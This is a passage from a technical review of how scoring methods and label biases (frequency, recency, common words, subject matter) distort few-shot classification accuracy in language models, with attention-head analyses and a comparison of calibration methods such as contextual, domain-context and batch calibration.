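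### How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring?

A scoring program can give formats different scores for reasons that have little to do with whether the answers are right. For example, a program that accepts only a letter at the start of the response will mark "The correct option is B" wrong even when B is right. A format that encourages full sentences will then get a low score even if every sentence contains the right letter.

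Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how responses are scored. They gave seven instruction-tuned models twelve versions of each prompt, which differed in wording as well as layout. They scored the responses with each test's conventional method, and again by having a second language model judge whether each response matched the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B's conventional scores ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the second model as judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The four open models also kept nearly the same ranking from one prompt to another under the second method, with an average correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.30 under conventional scoring.

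The judge was reliable, since three people who checked 3,600 responses mostly agreed with it. Their verdicts also show that average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, as long as about as many improve as get worse. On 27% of the questions, the model was right with some of the twelve prompts and wrong with others. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, this happened on 48% of the questions.

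Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, put questions from seven tests to four instruction-tuned models and asked for the answer in five forms, including plain text and JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs. The index is the highest accuracy minus the lowest across the five forms. A companion index is the same difference for the share of responses from which a scoring program could extract an answer. The table lists both in percentage points, averaged over the seven tests.

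| Instruction-tuned model | Range of accuracy | Range of readable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Accuracy rose and fell with readability, with a correlation of 0.825 across all combinations of model, test and form. When prompted for JSON without any extra markup, Phi-4 began 85% of its responses with the marks that open a code block. The program could read only 2.8% of its responses and scored 0.7% as correct. Some of the correlation is automatic, since the program counts every unreadable response as wrong. Mehta also cut responses off after 24 tokens, which may have removed the answer when the reasoning had to come first. The study still shows that accuracy can vary hugely with hardly any change in a model's knowledge.

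Ranking the label probabilities avoids this problem because it always returns one of the labels. Sclar and colleagues scored their models both ways. The median spread was between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model, when they matched the text the models wrote, and 7.5 points when they ranked the labels. A single small format change moved accuracy by at least five points 24% of the time with text matching and 11% of the time with ranking. Text matching therefore seems to account for much of the spread in those results, but not all of it. The 87.6-point spread for LLaMA-2-70B and the differences in *Mind the Gap* were both measured with ranking.

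The criticism in *Flaw or Artifact?* covers more than unreadable responses. The paper's conventional scores for multiple-choice questions, including the Gemma-2-9B scores that ranged from 25% to 90%, also came from ranking the options. One of the prompts asked the model to reply "I have chosen option" followed by its choice, so the natural first word of the reply is "I". A program that compares the probabilities of "A" and "B" at that point is comparing two very unlikely continuations, and the one it ranks higher may not be the option the model would have gone on to name.

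This is a good reason to distrust rankings for instruction-tuned models, which phrase answers in their own ways. It applies less to a base model with a few-shot prompt, where every example puts the label straight after "answer:". Even there, some formats make the model write something other than a label. In the 2023 experiments, accuracy by text matching correlated with how often the model produced any valid answer, at 0.64 to 0.76 for LLaMA-2 and above 0.93 for Falcon. But when a base model writes something else, the output may not contain a right answer that a better scoring program could find. Whether that output was a reasonable prediction depends on what type of document the formatting indicates.

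Tokenisation can also distort ranking scores. In the stereotype task, ranking gave 4.3% with colons and 82.6% without them. When the team scored the written answers by text matching instead, the format with colons did better, at 61.2% against 33.2%. One possible explanation is that the model tended to put a space between "answer:" and the label. Text matching ignores that space, but ranking the labels without it could give a very different result. If so, some of the largest spreads found by ranking are also scoring artefacts, caused by the tokeniser rather than by unreadable answers.

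## Why does the model lean towards frequent, recent and common labels?

When a base model labels a film review, the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative" depend on the review, the examples and the label names. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 leaned towards labels that appeared often among the examples, appeared near the end of the prompt, or were common words in the training text. These leanings tend to push all the answers in the same direction. Later studies of open models traced part of the effect to the components that copy labels from the examples to the answer.

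### Frequent labels

Majority-label bias is a model's tendency to choose the label that appears most often among the examples. Zhao and colleagues gave the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews, with varying mixes of positive and negative labels, and counted how often it answered "Positive" on a balanced test set. When one label outnumbered the other in the prompt, the model usually gave that label far too often.

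A prompt with a single example contains only one label. On DBPedia, where the model must sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, GPT-3's average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one. The model often repeated the example's category, which is right for only one entry in 14.

The bias also affects answers that the model writes freely. LAMA is a collection of facts with the last word missing, such as "Obama was born in". With four completed facts in the prompt, the model repeated one of their four answers 50.2% of the time, although the correct answer was among them only 24.7% of the time. So at least a quarter of all the model's answers were wrong repeats.

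Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested the extreme case on six newer base models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights. The task was to decide whether a short description fitted a dog or a cat. With eight examples all labelled "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs was 0% in four models, 1% in the fifth and 12% in the sixth. With balanced labels, it was between 51% and 86%. These figures cover only descriptions of dogs; on a test with equal numbers of dogs and cats, accuracy would have fallen only to about 50%. The biggest model, Qwen3-8B, did much better when seven of the eight labels were "cat", getting 42% of the dogs right.

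### Recent labels

Recency bias can outweigh majority-label bias. When Zhao and colleagues put three positive reviews before one negative review, GPT-3 answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time. On a balanced test, a model that does this can't score much above 60%, because at best it gets all the negative reviews and about a fifth of the positive ones right. GPT-3 also leaned strongly towards "Negative" when two positive reviews were followed by two negative ones.

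The team measured the same effect on LAMA by checking which example's answer the model repeated. The table compares how often the model gave each answer with how often that answer was correct.

| Position of the example | Model gave its answer (%) | Its answer was correct (%) | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20.7 | 12.2 | 8.5 |
| Second | 19.8 | 11.5 | 8.3 |
| Third | 29.9 | 15.6 | 14.3 |
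| Fourth | 26.8 | 10.7 | 16.1 |

The model repeated all four answers too often, and the excess was nearly twice as large for the last two as for the first two. These percentages add up to more than the 50.2% above, presumably because examples in the same prompt sometimes shared an answer. They come from only three sets of examples, so the small difference between the third and fourth positions may be due to chance.

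Liu found a much sharper effect of position. Starting from the prompt with eight "cat" labels, Liu replaced one example with a correctly labelled dog. This raised accuracy on dogs from 0% to 100% when the new example came last, but had no effect when it came first. The new example may have helped partly because it resembled the test input, but resemblance alone can't explain the difference, since it was the same in both positions.

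### Common words

Common-token bias is a model's tendency to give answers that are frequent in its training text. On LAMA, GPT-3 often answered with a common name such as "America" when the correct answer was a rarer one. On DBPedia, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the test contained equal numbers of both.

Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3 prompts without examples and found a correlation of 0.67 between how often it chose each of the 14 DBPedia categories and how common the category's name was in Google's word counts. Word frequency could therefore account for a little under half of the variation between categories (0.67² is 0.45). Some of the rest may come from how broad the words are, since many kinds of encyclopedia entry mention books. With only 14 names, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

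Newer models also lean towards certain labels. *RBCorr* (2026) tested base and instruction-tuned models with few-shot prompts and found that all of them leaned moderately towards "No" on yes-or-no questions. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, where the labels were numbers, Llama 3.1 8B never chose "2". These results don't show whether the lean comes from the frequency of the words, the examples or the kind of question.

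### A shifted threshold

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the three biases usually had the same effect as moving the cut-off between the two labels. For one film-review prompt, they plotted the probability of "Positive" for 25 test reviews. Many negative reviews got more than 50%, so GPT-3 labelled them "Positive". The positive reviews generally got even higher probabilities, so with a cut-off of 68% instead of 50%, the model would have been right on 94% of the validation set. The team found this cut-off using the correct answers, so 94% is the best that a single cut-off could do for this prompt.

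It is easier to see what the shift does in odds. A probability of 68% is odds of 0.68/0.32, or about 2.1 to 1. Raising the cut-off to 68% gives the same answers as dividing every review's odds by 2.1 and keeping the cut-off at 50%. A review that the model calls 60% positive has odds of 1.5 to 1. After the correction its odds are about 0.7 to 1, or 41%, so the answer changes to "Negative". In logarithms, the model's output is roughly

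log-odds of "Positive" = evidence from the review + shift,

where the shift is the same for every review. Here it is ln 2.1, or about 0.75 nats.

A shift in the log-odds can greatly reduce accuracy even if the model ranks reviews just as well as before. Suppose the log-odds for positive and negative reviews follow two bell curves of equal width, and the best cut-off gives 94% accuracy. Accuracy falls to 85% if the cut-off is wrong by one standard deviation, and to 54% if it is wrong by three. The largest effect of example order in the 2021 experiments, from 93.4% to 54.3%, is about what a shift of three standard deviations would produce.

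This may also explain why a good order for one model is often a bad order for another. If the biases roughly add up in log-odds, two models with the same recency bias can have different best orders. A model that leans towards "Positive" because of the label names would do better when a negative example at the end pulls it back, but the same ending would make a model that already leans towards "Negative" do worse.

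With more than two labels, each label has its own multiplier. Contextual calibration is meant to estimate these multipliers by giving the model a test input with no content.

### When an answer has several names

In the invented example from the start, "Positive" got 30%, "Negative" got 20% and everything else got 50%. Some of that 50% may have gone to words like "Great" or "Bad", which mean much the same as the labels but don't count towards them. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, argue that this can make a model choose the wrong answer. Probabilities must add up to one, so an answer with many synonyms may get less probability than one with few.

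One of their questions asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A base model is likely to give "bathtub" a high probability, but "bathtub" isn't an option, and "whirlpool bath" may end up below "puddle". They also found that GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but "Canada" above "U.S. of A." The second result could equally be common-token bias, since "U.S. of A." is rare and also has more popular synonyms.

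An experiment to isolate the competition used COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects. Normally, a model compares the probabilities of two endings, such as "The bar closed because it was crowded" and "The bar closed because it was 3 AM". The flipped version compares the probability of "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". Both options are then scored on the same words, so synonyms can't favour either one. In the normal version, GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" about 50 times the probability of "it was 3:30 AM", although both are good explanations. In the flipped version, the two explanations made the closing about equally probable.

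Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition was the main reason plain probabilities did badly, but their accuracy figures give this only weak support. Across eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, all base models, flipping the questions changed accuracy by −1.6 to +4.0 points, with an average gain of 0.7. Flipping lowered the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 85.2% to 83.6%, while a different correction raised it to 89.2% on the normal questions. That correction divides each ending's probability by its probability after "because" alone. The flipped sentences are less natural, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

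Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, showed that competition from synonyms can't change the answer if the probability outside the list of options is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has 55%, "puddle" has 35% and everything off the list has 10%. Even if all of that 10% belonged to synonyms of "puddle", its total would be 45%, still below 55%. In the film-review example, the gap is 10 points and the outside probability is 50%, so competition could have changed that answer.

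The study tested three base models (two sizes of GPT-3, and OPT 30B from Meta) and three models with further training. When the prompt listed the options and included even one solved example, competition could not have affected the answers to most questions. But accuracy did not always improve, and listing the options lowered it substantially for OPT 30B and the smaller GPT-3. Synonyms are therefore probably a minor problem in few-shot classification, where the examples show which words can serve as labels.

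### When the subject favours a label

A model can also lean towards a label because of the general subject of the test inputs. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) calls this domain-label bias. Its example is a model that labels patients "sick" or "healthy" from medical notes. Medical language appears more often in texts about sick people, so the vocabulary of almost any note makes the model lean towards "sick".

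They measured the effect by replacing the test input with random words. On a task that asks whether tweets are hateful, random English words gave GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion weights, no preference for either label. Random words from the tweets made it 95% sure of "hate". The team scores the bias as

½ × Σ |P(label | random English words) − P(label | random words from the test)|,

where the sum runs over all the labels. If the English words gave 50% to each label, the score for the hate-speech task would be ½ × (0.45 + 0.45), or 0.45. On film reviews, they found no such bias.

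A string of words taken from hateful and harmless tweets contains some evidence of hate speech, so a lean towards "hate" is understandable, but nearly half of the tweets in the test are harmless. The model responds to how the tweets differ from ordinary English rather than to how they differ from each other, which is what the task depends on. This again puts the cut-off in the wrong place. On the tests with the strongest domain-label bias, GPT-J rarely did better than random guessing, whichever examples were in the prompt.

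### How attention copies labels

All these models are transformers, networks that pass a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. In every layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part then processes each token separately. A head assigns each earlier token j a score sⱼ and divides its attention among the tokens in proportion to exp(sⱼ), so the shares add up to one.

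At the end of a few-shot prompt, some attention heads put much of their attention on the examples' labels and make those labels more probable as the next token. This could produce both majority-label and recency bias. If four examples have equal attention scores and three of them are labelled "Positive", then "Positive" gets three quarters of the attention that goes to labels. If the last example's score is instead 1 higher than the others, its label gets about 2.7 times as much attention as each of the other labels.

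In *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) looked for such heads in two base models, Llama-7B and GPT-J. They replaced the usual labels with "foo" and "bar", and in each model they found six heads that supported "foo" and six that supported "bar". Disabling the six heads that supported the correct label reduced average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. In Llama-7B, disabling the "foo" heads cut accuracy to almost zero when the answer was "foo" but raised it from 89.0% to 99.2% when the answer was "bar". The model could still answer, but its cut-off between the two labels had shifted in favour of "bar".

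They propose that these heads compare the test input with each example and copy the labels of those that match. The main experiment doesn't show this clearly, because the correct label was always the label of the last two examples, so a model that repeated the latest label would have scored 100%. Adjusting the heads' attention to offset the unequal label counts reduced majority-label bias by 22%, and removing the effect of token position from the same heads reduced recency bias by 17%. Most of each bias must therefore have come from somewhere else.

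*UniBias* (2024) also found attention heads in the base model Llama-2 7B that consistently favoured the last example. It traced the preference for particular label names to the feed-forward layers. This makes sense because that preference exists even without examples, when there are no earlier labels for the heads to copy.

### Heads that favour the last label and heads that oppose it

Gao and Gao give the most complete account so far. They studied three base models, Qwen3-4B-Base, SmolLM3-3B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B, mostly with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". In Qwen3-4B-Base, about twenty heads in the middle layers store the class of each example's sentence at the label that follows it. Later, about ninety heads called readers compare the class of the test sentence with these stored classes and copy the labels that match. About two dozen other heads, called brakes, make the most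 recent label less probable.

A test on Qwen3-4B-Base shows that this lean depends on the example sentences as well as the label counts. Gao and Gao replaced one example's sentence with one of the opposite class but kept the label. With six examples in the prompt, this lowered the correct label's margin over the other label by 2.87 nats on average. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class and length changed the margin by only 0.08 nats.

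They then disabled either 20 readers or 24 brakes by replacing each head's output with its average over many prompts. As a control, they did the same to equal numbers of random heads from the same layers. They chose the heads on one batch of prompts and tested them on another. The table gives the average change in the margin with twelve examples, in nats.

| Base model | Readers disabled | Random heads disabled | Brakes disabled | Random heads disabled |
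|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | −0.74 | +0.02 | +1.39 | +0.22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.56 | 0.00 | +1.90 | +0.12 |

In Qwen3-4B-Base, disabling the reader heads reduced the average margin to about zero, and disabling the brake heads roughly tripled the margin. Disabling any single head had little effect, at most 0.14 nats in Qwen3-4B-Base and 0.12 in Llama-3.2-3B, so a search for one responsible head would have missed both groups.

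The readers are a source of recency bias. They score the last label 0.5 to 0.85 higher than the first, which gives it about 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention if everything else is equal. The brakes counteract this bias, and when they were disabled, the model favoured whichever label came last. Disabling them also increased the average margin, because the brakes oppose the latest label even when it is correct. They therefore make the model less dependent on order but weaken some right answers. In SmolLM3-3B-Base, three heads account for most of the effect of order.

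This doesn't fully explain the 2021 results. For one negative example at the end to outweigh three positive ones through attention alone, it would need more than three times as much attention as each of them. The readers' preference for late labels is too weak for that, even without brakes. GPT-3 may have had a stronger preference or weaker brakes, but Zhao and colleagues could see only its output probabilities, so they couldn't check.

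Adding up attention also doesn't fully explain majority-label bias. Gao and Gao found that in longer prompts, extra matching examples mostly shared the same amount of attention. One strong reader gave matching labels 18% of its attention when there were six of them and 19% when there were nine. The two also found that the last feed-forward layers favour the label that has appeared most often, which could add to the bias without any change in attention. These results all come from short sentences with arbitrary labels that were usually balanced, so they are better evidence about recency than about frequency.

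Liu examined the internals of two models in the extreme case where all eight examples have the same label. In Pythia-1B, a base model, Liu took the attention outputs of three of the 16 layers from a run with balanced labels and inserted them into a run with eight "cat" labels. This raised the average probability of "dog" from 4.8% to 43.1%, almost the same as the 44.3% with balanced labels. Inserting the outputs of four of the model's 128 heads recovered 88% of the difference. However, disabling the heads that seemed to promote "cat" most did not remove the bias, so other heads must be able to produce it too.

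Liu converted Llama-3.2-1B's internal states at each layer into probabilities, as if that layer were the last. In the middle layers, "dog" ranked above "cat" for nearly every dog, even with eight "cat" labels in the prompt, but by the fourteenth layer it almost never did. Liu concludes that the model identifies the animal correctly and later layers override the answer. That would fit the idea of a shifted threshold, but the test inputs were all dogs, so the result would look the same if the middle layers leaned towards "dog" for every input.

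### Knowing the labels and choosing between them

A model that has copied the list of labels from its prompt may still choose the wrong one. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, found that largely different heads handle these two steps. They tested Llama3-8B and five other models, listed under their base versions' names, with eight examples from each of seven classification tasks. For every head, they measured how strongly its output pointed towards the labels in general and how strongly it favoured the correct label over the others. They then disabled the top 3% of heads on each measure.

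In Llama3-8B, disabling the heads that pointed towards the labels in general reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy fell too. Disabling the heads that favoured the correct label reduced accuracy by about 30 points but the share of valid labels by only about 10, so the model still usually gave a valid label but more often the wrong one. The first group of heads mostly attended to the examples' labels and was similar from task to task, while the second mostly attended to the test input and varied more.

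The team checked the separation by scrambling the letters in the examples' sentences, so that the model could not learn how sentences relate to labels. Disabling the heads that favoured the correct label then made almost no difference, while disabling the others still greatly reduced performance.

When Liu labelled the dog and cat examples with a mixture of five meaningless words, four of the base models put between 42% and 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu concludes that a model treats the labels in its prompt as a complete list of possible answers. But another of Liu's experiments suggests that models do this less strictly when the labels are meaningful. When the examples included cats, birds and fish but no dogs, Llama-3.2-1B still gave "dog" a probability of 35% for descriptions of dogs, and Qwen3-8B gave it 41%. Only Pythia-1B gave it a probability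 near zero, at 3.5%.

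## How much of the error does calibration remove?

Calibration measures how far a prompt shifts all of a model's answers towards one label, then corrects for that shift without changing the model or the prompt. In the original experiments on GPT-3, it removed more than half of the errors on some tasks and almost none on others. It works when the model's probabilities already separate the classes and only the cut-off is wrong. It can reduce accuracy when one class really is more common than the others.

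### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues reasoned that a test input with no content should not favour any label. They kept the two examples in the film-review prompt and replaced the test review with "N/A". An unbiased model would have given each label a probability of 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%.

Their method, contextual calibration, uses this result to correct the real answers. It takes the label probabilities for the content-free input, divides each test input's label probabilities by them, and picks the label with the largest result:

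answer = the label y with the largest P(y | test input, prompt) / P(y | "N/A", prompt).

Suppose GPT-3 gives a review 60% for "Positive" and 40% for "Negative". Dividing each probability by the measured lean toward that label gives 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05. Rescaled to add up to one, these are 48% and 52%, so the answer changes to "Negative". With two labels, the method is equivalent to raising the cut-off for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%, or subtracting about 0.48 nats from the log-odds of "Positive" for every review. The experimenter has to repeat the measurement for each new prompt, because the lean changes with the examples, their order and the format.

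By Bayes' rule, the probability of a label given a review is proportional to the probability of the label before anyone reads the review, multiplied by the probability of the review given the label. The result for "N/A" estimates the first of these, so dividing by it leaves only the probability of the review given the label. Choosing an answer on that basis assumes that all the labels were equally likely to begin with.

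### Results on GPT-3

The table shows some of the team's results with four examples in the prompt. Accuracy is in percent, averaged over five sets of examples, with the standard deviation in brackets. The last column shows the reduction in wrong answers.

| Task | GPT-3 size | Before | After | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 175B | 61.0 (10.9) | 85.9 (1.3) | 64% |
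| Film reviews (SST-2) | 2.7B | 59.1 (10.2) | 79.9 (7.8) | 51% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 175B | 93.6 (3.3) | 94.3 (1.0) | 11% |
| Types of question (TREC) | 175B | 60.2 (7.6) | 69.7 (1.4) | 24% |
| Encyclopedia entries (DBPedia) | 175B | 84.6 (5.8) | 86.9 (4.0) | 15% |
| Whether one text implies another (RTE) | 175B | 58.7 (11.9) | 60.4 (8.1) | 4% |

The paper's summary reports gains of up to 30 percentage points, and a few in its full results are larger. Without any examples, calibration raised the largest model's accuracy on encyclopedia entries from 22.0% to 59.7%. On RTE, also without examples, the same model's accuracy stayed at 57.8%. That is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so a better cut-off could probably have recovered little.

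Calibration also made some results worse. The worst case was GPT-2 on CB, another test of whether one text implies another. Accuracy without examples fell from 44.6% to 17.9%, below the roughly 33% expected from guessing randomly among CB's three labels.

For news topics, Zhao and colleagues compared contextual calibration with the best multipliers they could find by using the correct answers. Contextual calibration was nearly as accurate, so a better estimate of the model's bias toward certain labels would have added little accuracy on that task. Across 15 prompt formats for film reviews, calibration raised both the average and the lowest accuracy and narrowed the differences between formats.

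The benefit of calibration depends on the choice of content-free text, even though the method is meant to reduce the effect of arbitrary wording. With one example in the prompt, accuracy on film reviews was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% when the content-free text was "the", 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.4% with "the man". Strings of random letters did about as well as "the man". For news topics, accuracy ranged from 57.3% to 66.5% depending on the string, compared with 48.5% without calibration. The team chose to average the results for "N/A", an empty string and a placeholder for a hidden word.

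### Random words from the test

Fei and colleagues found that calibrating GPT-J with "N/A" left it leaning slightly towards "positive" on three sets of reviews, and that repeating "N/A" several times made the lean stronger. The model must have treated "N/A" as slightly negative, so dividing by the label probabilities it gave for that input overcorrected. Calibrating with the same number of random English words did not cause this problem.

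Random English words still miss the lean that comes from the subject of the test inputs, as when the vocabulary of tweets makes GPT-J expect hate speech. The team's method, domain-context calibration, therefore draws random words from the test inputs themselves. Each random text is as long as an average input, and the method averages the label probabilities over M of them:

estimated lean towards y = (1/M) × Σ P(y | random text j, prompt), summed over j = 1 to M.

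It then divides the model's label probabilities by this estimate, as contextual calibration does. The researchers used 20 random texts and found that about 50 unlabelled inputs supplied enough words for them.

The correction can be large. If the model gives random words from the tweets a 95% probability of "hate", the odds are 19 to 1. A tweet that gets 90% has odds of 9 to 1, so it scores as less hateful than the random words. Dividing 9 by 19 gives corrected odds of 0.47 to 1, or 32%, and the answer changes to "neutral".

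The next table gives average macro-F1 scores on three tweet tasks (hate speech, irony and offensive language) with eight examples in the prompt. Macro-F1 resembles accuracy but gives every class equal weight, however rare.

| Model | No calibration | Contextual | Domain-context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-3 175B | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |

Without examples, contextual calibration lowered GPT-J's score on these tasks from 56.0 to 30.9, while domain-context calibration raised it to 65.9. Across a wider range of tasks (24 for GPT-J), domain-context calibration improved the average score by 20% for GPT-J and 18% for GPT-3.

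Fei and colleagues also tried replacing the label names "neutral" and "hate" with "X" and "Y". This removed the bias from the words themselves, but GPT-J scored highest with the original names after domain-context calibration. The meaningful names evidently helped it classify the tweets, even though they also biased it strongly towards one answer.

### Averages over real inputs

Content-free text is less suitable for calibration when a task involves two pieces of text. In QNLI, the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. If an experimenter puts "N/A" in both places, the two match exactly, which biases the model toward answering yes. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Batch Calibration* that random words can also be accidentally related in this way.

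Their method does without artificial text. It estimates the lean from the model's average output over M real test inputs, whose correct labels it does not need:

estimated lean towards y = (1/M) × Σ P(y | test input i, prompt), summed over i = 1 to M.

In practice, the method subtracts each label's average log probability instead of dividing by an average probability. It requires no extra runs of the model, because it uses the outputs for the test inputs, which the experimenter needs anyway. About ten inputs are enough for a good estimate.

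The team tested two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 with one example per class. Most of the 13 tasks involved two pieces of text. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | QNLI, PaLM 2-S | QNLI, PaLM 2-L | 13 tasks, PaLM 2-S | 13 tasks, PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 81.2 | 64.7 | 66.2 | 75.2 |
| Contextual | 56.9 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 77.8 |
| Domain-context | 65.6 | 69.0 | 65.0 | 76.9 |
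| Batch | 82.5 | 87.9 | 74.4 | 81.1 |

For the smaller model, both of the older methods did worse on average than no calibration. Batch calibration did better, but it lowered some scores. With the larger model, it reduced accuracy on two tests of whether sentences mean the same thing, from 73.2% to 70.4% and from 82.6% to 79.6%. A variant uses labelled data to choose how much of the estimated lean to subtract. With the smaller model, this raised accuracy on the first of these tests from 68.6% to 74.3%, so subtracting the whole estimate was not the best choice there.

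*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful independent test. It compares several ways of making models less sensitive to format, using 52 tasks, ten formats per task and eight open models with up to 9 billion weights. The models appear to have been instruction-tuned, judging by the paper's description of their further training. Batch calibration raised average accuracy in all eight models and significantly reduced the performance spread in six.

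Averaging probabilities over several formats reduced the spread in four models but lowered accuracy, because one bad format could skew the average. Further training on examples in many formats raised accuracy a lot but reduced the spread in only one model, which is surprising because the training was meant to teach the models to ignore format.

Batch calibration needs the label probabilities, which companies don't always reveal for their models. For GPT-4.1, Seleznyov and colleagues instead asked each question in several formats and took the most common answer. On ten tasks, this reduced the average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points.

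### Choosing an order by its predictions

An experimenter can also look for an order of examples that doesn't strongly bias the model toward particular labels, rather than adjust the probabilities. Lu and colleagues found a way to do this without labelled data beyond the examples in the prompt.

First, the model continues the prompt under each of the 24 possible orders of four examples, writing new inputs in the same style. The researchers pool these inputs and throw away the labels that the model wrote with them, because many could be wrong. The model then labels every pooled input under each order. An order's score is the entropy of the resulting labels,

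entropy = −Σ p(y) × ln p(y),

where p(y) is the share of the inputs that received label y. If an order leads the model to label 12 of 24 reviews positive and 12 negative, the entropy is 0.69, the highest possible with two labels. If the split is 22 to 2, the entropy is 0.29. The researchers keep the four orders with the highest scores.

Choosing orders this way improved accuracy by 13% in relative terms, averaged over eleven tasks and six models. On film reviews, accuracy for the GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights rose from 66.8% to 81.8%, while the four orders that were actually best averaged 86.1%. Using two of the four examples to test orders of the other two gave only 71.4%. A second score, the average entropy of the label probabilities for each input, penalises orders that make the model overconfident. Choosing orders by this score gave a smaller improvement of 9.6%.

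A model that answered at random would get a nearly perfect entropy score, so an even split of labels doesn't guarantee that any of them are right. With the 2.7-billion-weight GPT-3 model, the orders chosen by entropy averaged only 80.2% accuracy on film reviews, compared with 78.0% for all orders and 89.8% for the best four.

### When one class is more common

All these methods push the answers towards an even split, which suits most of the standard tests because their designers balanced the classes. Eight of Lu and colleagues' eleven datasets were balanced. Choosing orders by entropy gave an average gain over the six models of only 0.6 points on TREC, which is unbalanced, compared with 8.4 on film reviews. TREC also has six classes instead of two, so the imbalance may not be the only reason for the smaller gain.

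Batch calibration can add errors when a model has no bias to correct. Suppose 90% of tweets are harmless and the model's probabilities are accurate, so its probability for "harmless" averages 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. If the model gives one tweet an 80% probability of being harmless, or odds of 4 to 1, batch calibration divides 4 by 9. The new odds are 0.44 to 1, or a probability of 31%, so the answer changes to "hateful". This change is usually wrong, because four out of five tweets with an original probability of 80% are harmless.

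*Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (Gundem, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the full correction, which divides by the model's own prior odds for a label and multiplies by the label's true odds. In a balanced test the true odds are 1, so multiplying by them changes nothing. In the example they are 9 to 1, and multiplying by them restores the original 80%. The experimenter must therefore know how common each class is, which a few examples chosen for a prompt may not show.

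Seleznyov and colleagues tested the effect of uneven classes by removing inputs from their 52 tasks until the most common class made up 90% of each. They scored the methods by Matthews correlation, which is near zero for a model that always gives the most common answer, and ranked them from 1 (best) to 5. On the original tasks, batch calibration had an average rank of 2.6, ahead of ordinary few-shot prompting, which leaves the answers uncorrected, at 2.9. On the unbalanced tasks, ordinary prompting did better, with an average rank of 2.7 compared with 3.2 for batch calibration.

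### Recovering information that the answers hid

Calibration divides every input's label probabilities by the same numbers, so it adds no information about any particular input. If accuracy rises from 61.0% to 85.9%, the original probabilities must already have distinguished the classes, but choosing the most probable label put the boundary between them in the wrong place. The uncorrected score therefore understated how well the model could tell them apart.

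Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, looked for cases where a model gives nearly every input the same label. They tested five models, including the base model Qwen3.5-9B-Base and three diffusion models, which fill in missing tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They used eight examples, alternating between the two classes, and 20 pairs of label names. With some pairs, Qwen3.5-9B-Base chose the two labels almost equally often. When the names for good and bad reviews were "kind" and "cruel", it chose "kind" every time.

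Of 86 combinations of model and label names, 45 collapsed in this way. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of them. Batch calibration brought all 45 back to an even split and restored accuracy in 36. The even split is weak evidence that calibration worked, because subtracting the average will usually put about half the inputs on each side of the cut-off, even if their scores are pure noise. The restored accuracy is much stronger evidence, since noise would have left it at 50%. Accuracy was not restored in the other nine because their scores contained no information about the input.

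Calibration was less successful in *TriCalRAG*, a study of computer logs. Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) asked two instruction-tuned models whether short extracts from four sets of logs showed a fault, and half of the extracts did. They counted a result as lopsided if the model reported a fault in fewer than 15% or more than 85% of the extracts. The table gives the number of lopsided results out of eight for each kind of prompt.

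| Prompt | No calibration | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Two fixed examples | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Three similar past cases, with labels | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Patel and colleagues conclude that correcting a fixed bias can't reproduce the benefit of showing the model similar cases. That seems right, because similar cases give the model new information about each extract and calibration doesn't. But their results don't show that the models lacked information without those cases. Batch calibration can leave answers lopsided when a few extreme scores distort the average. If 90 extracts score 1 and ten score −9, the average is 0, and 90% of the extracts remain on the same side. A cut-off at the median score would have split the models' answers far more evenly, and only the accuracy at that cut-off would show whether the models could tell the faults apart.

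### Errors that remain

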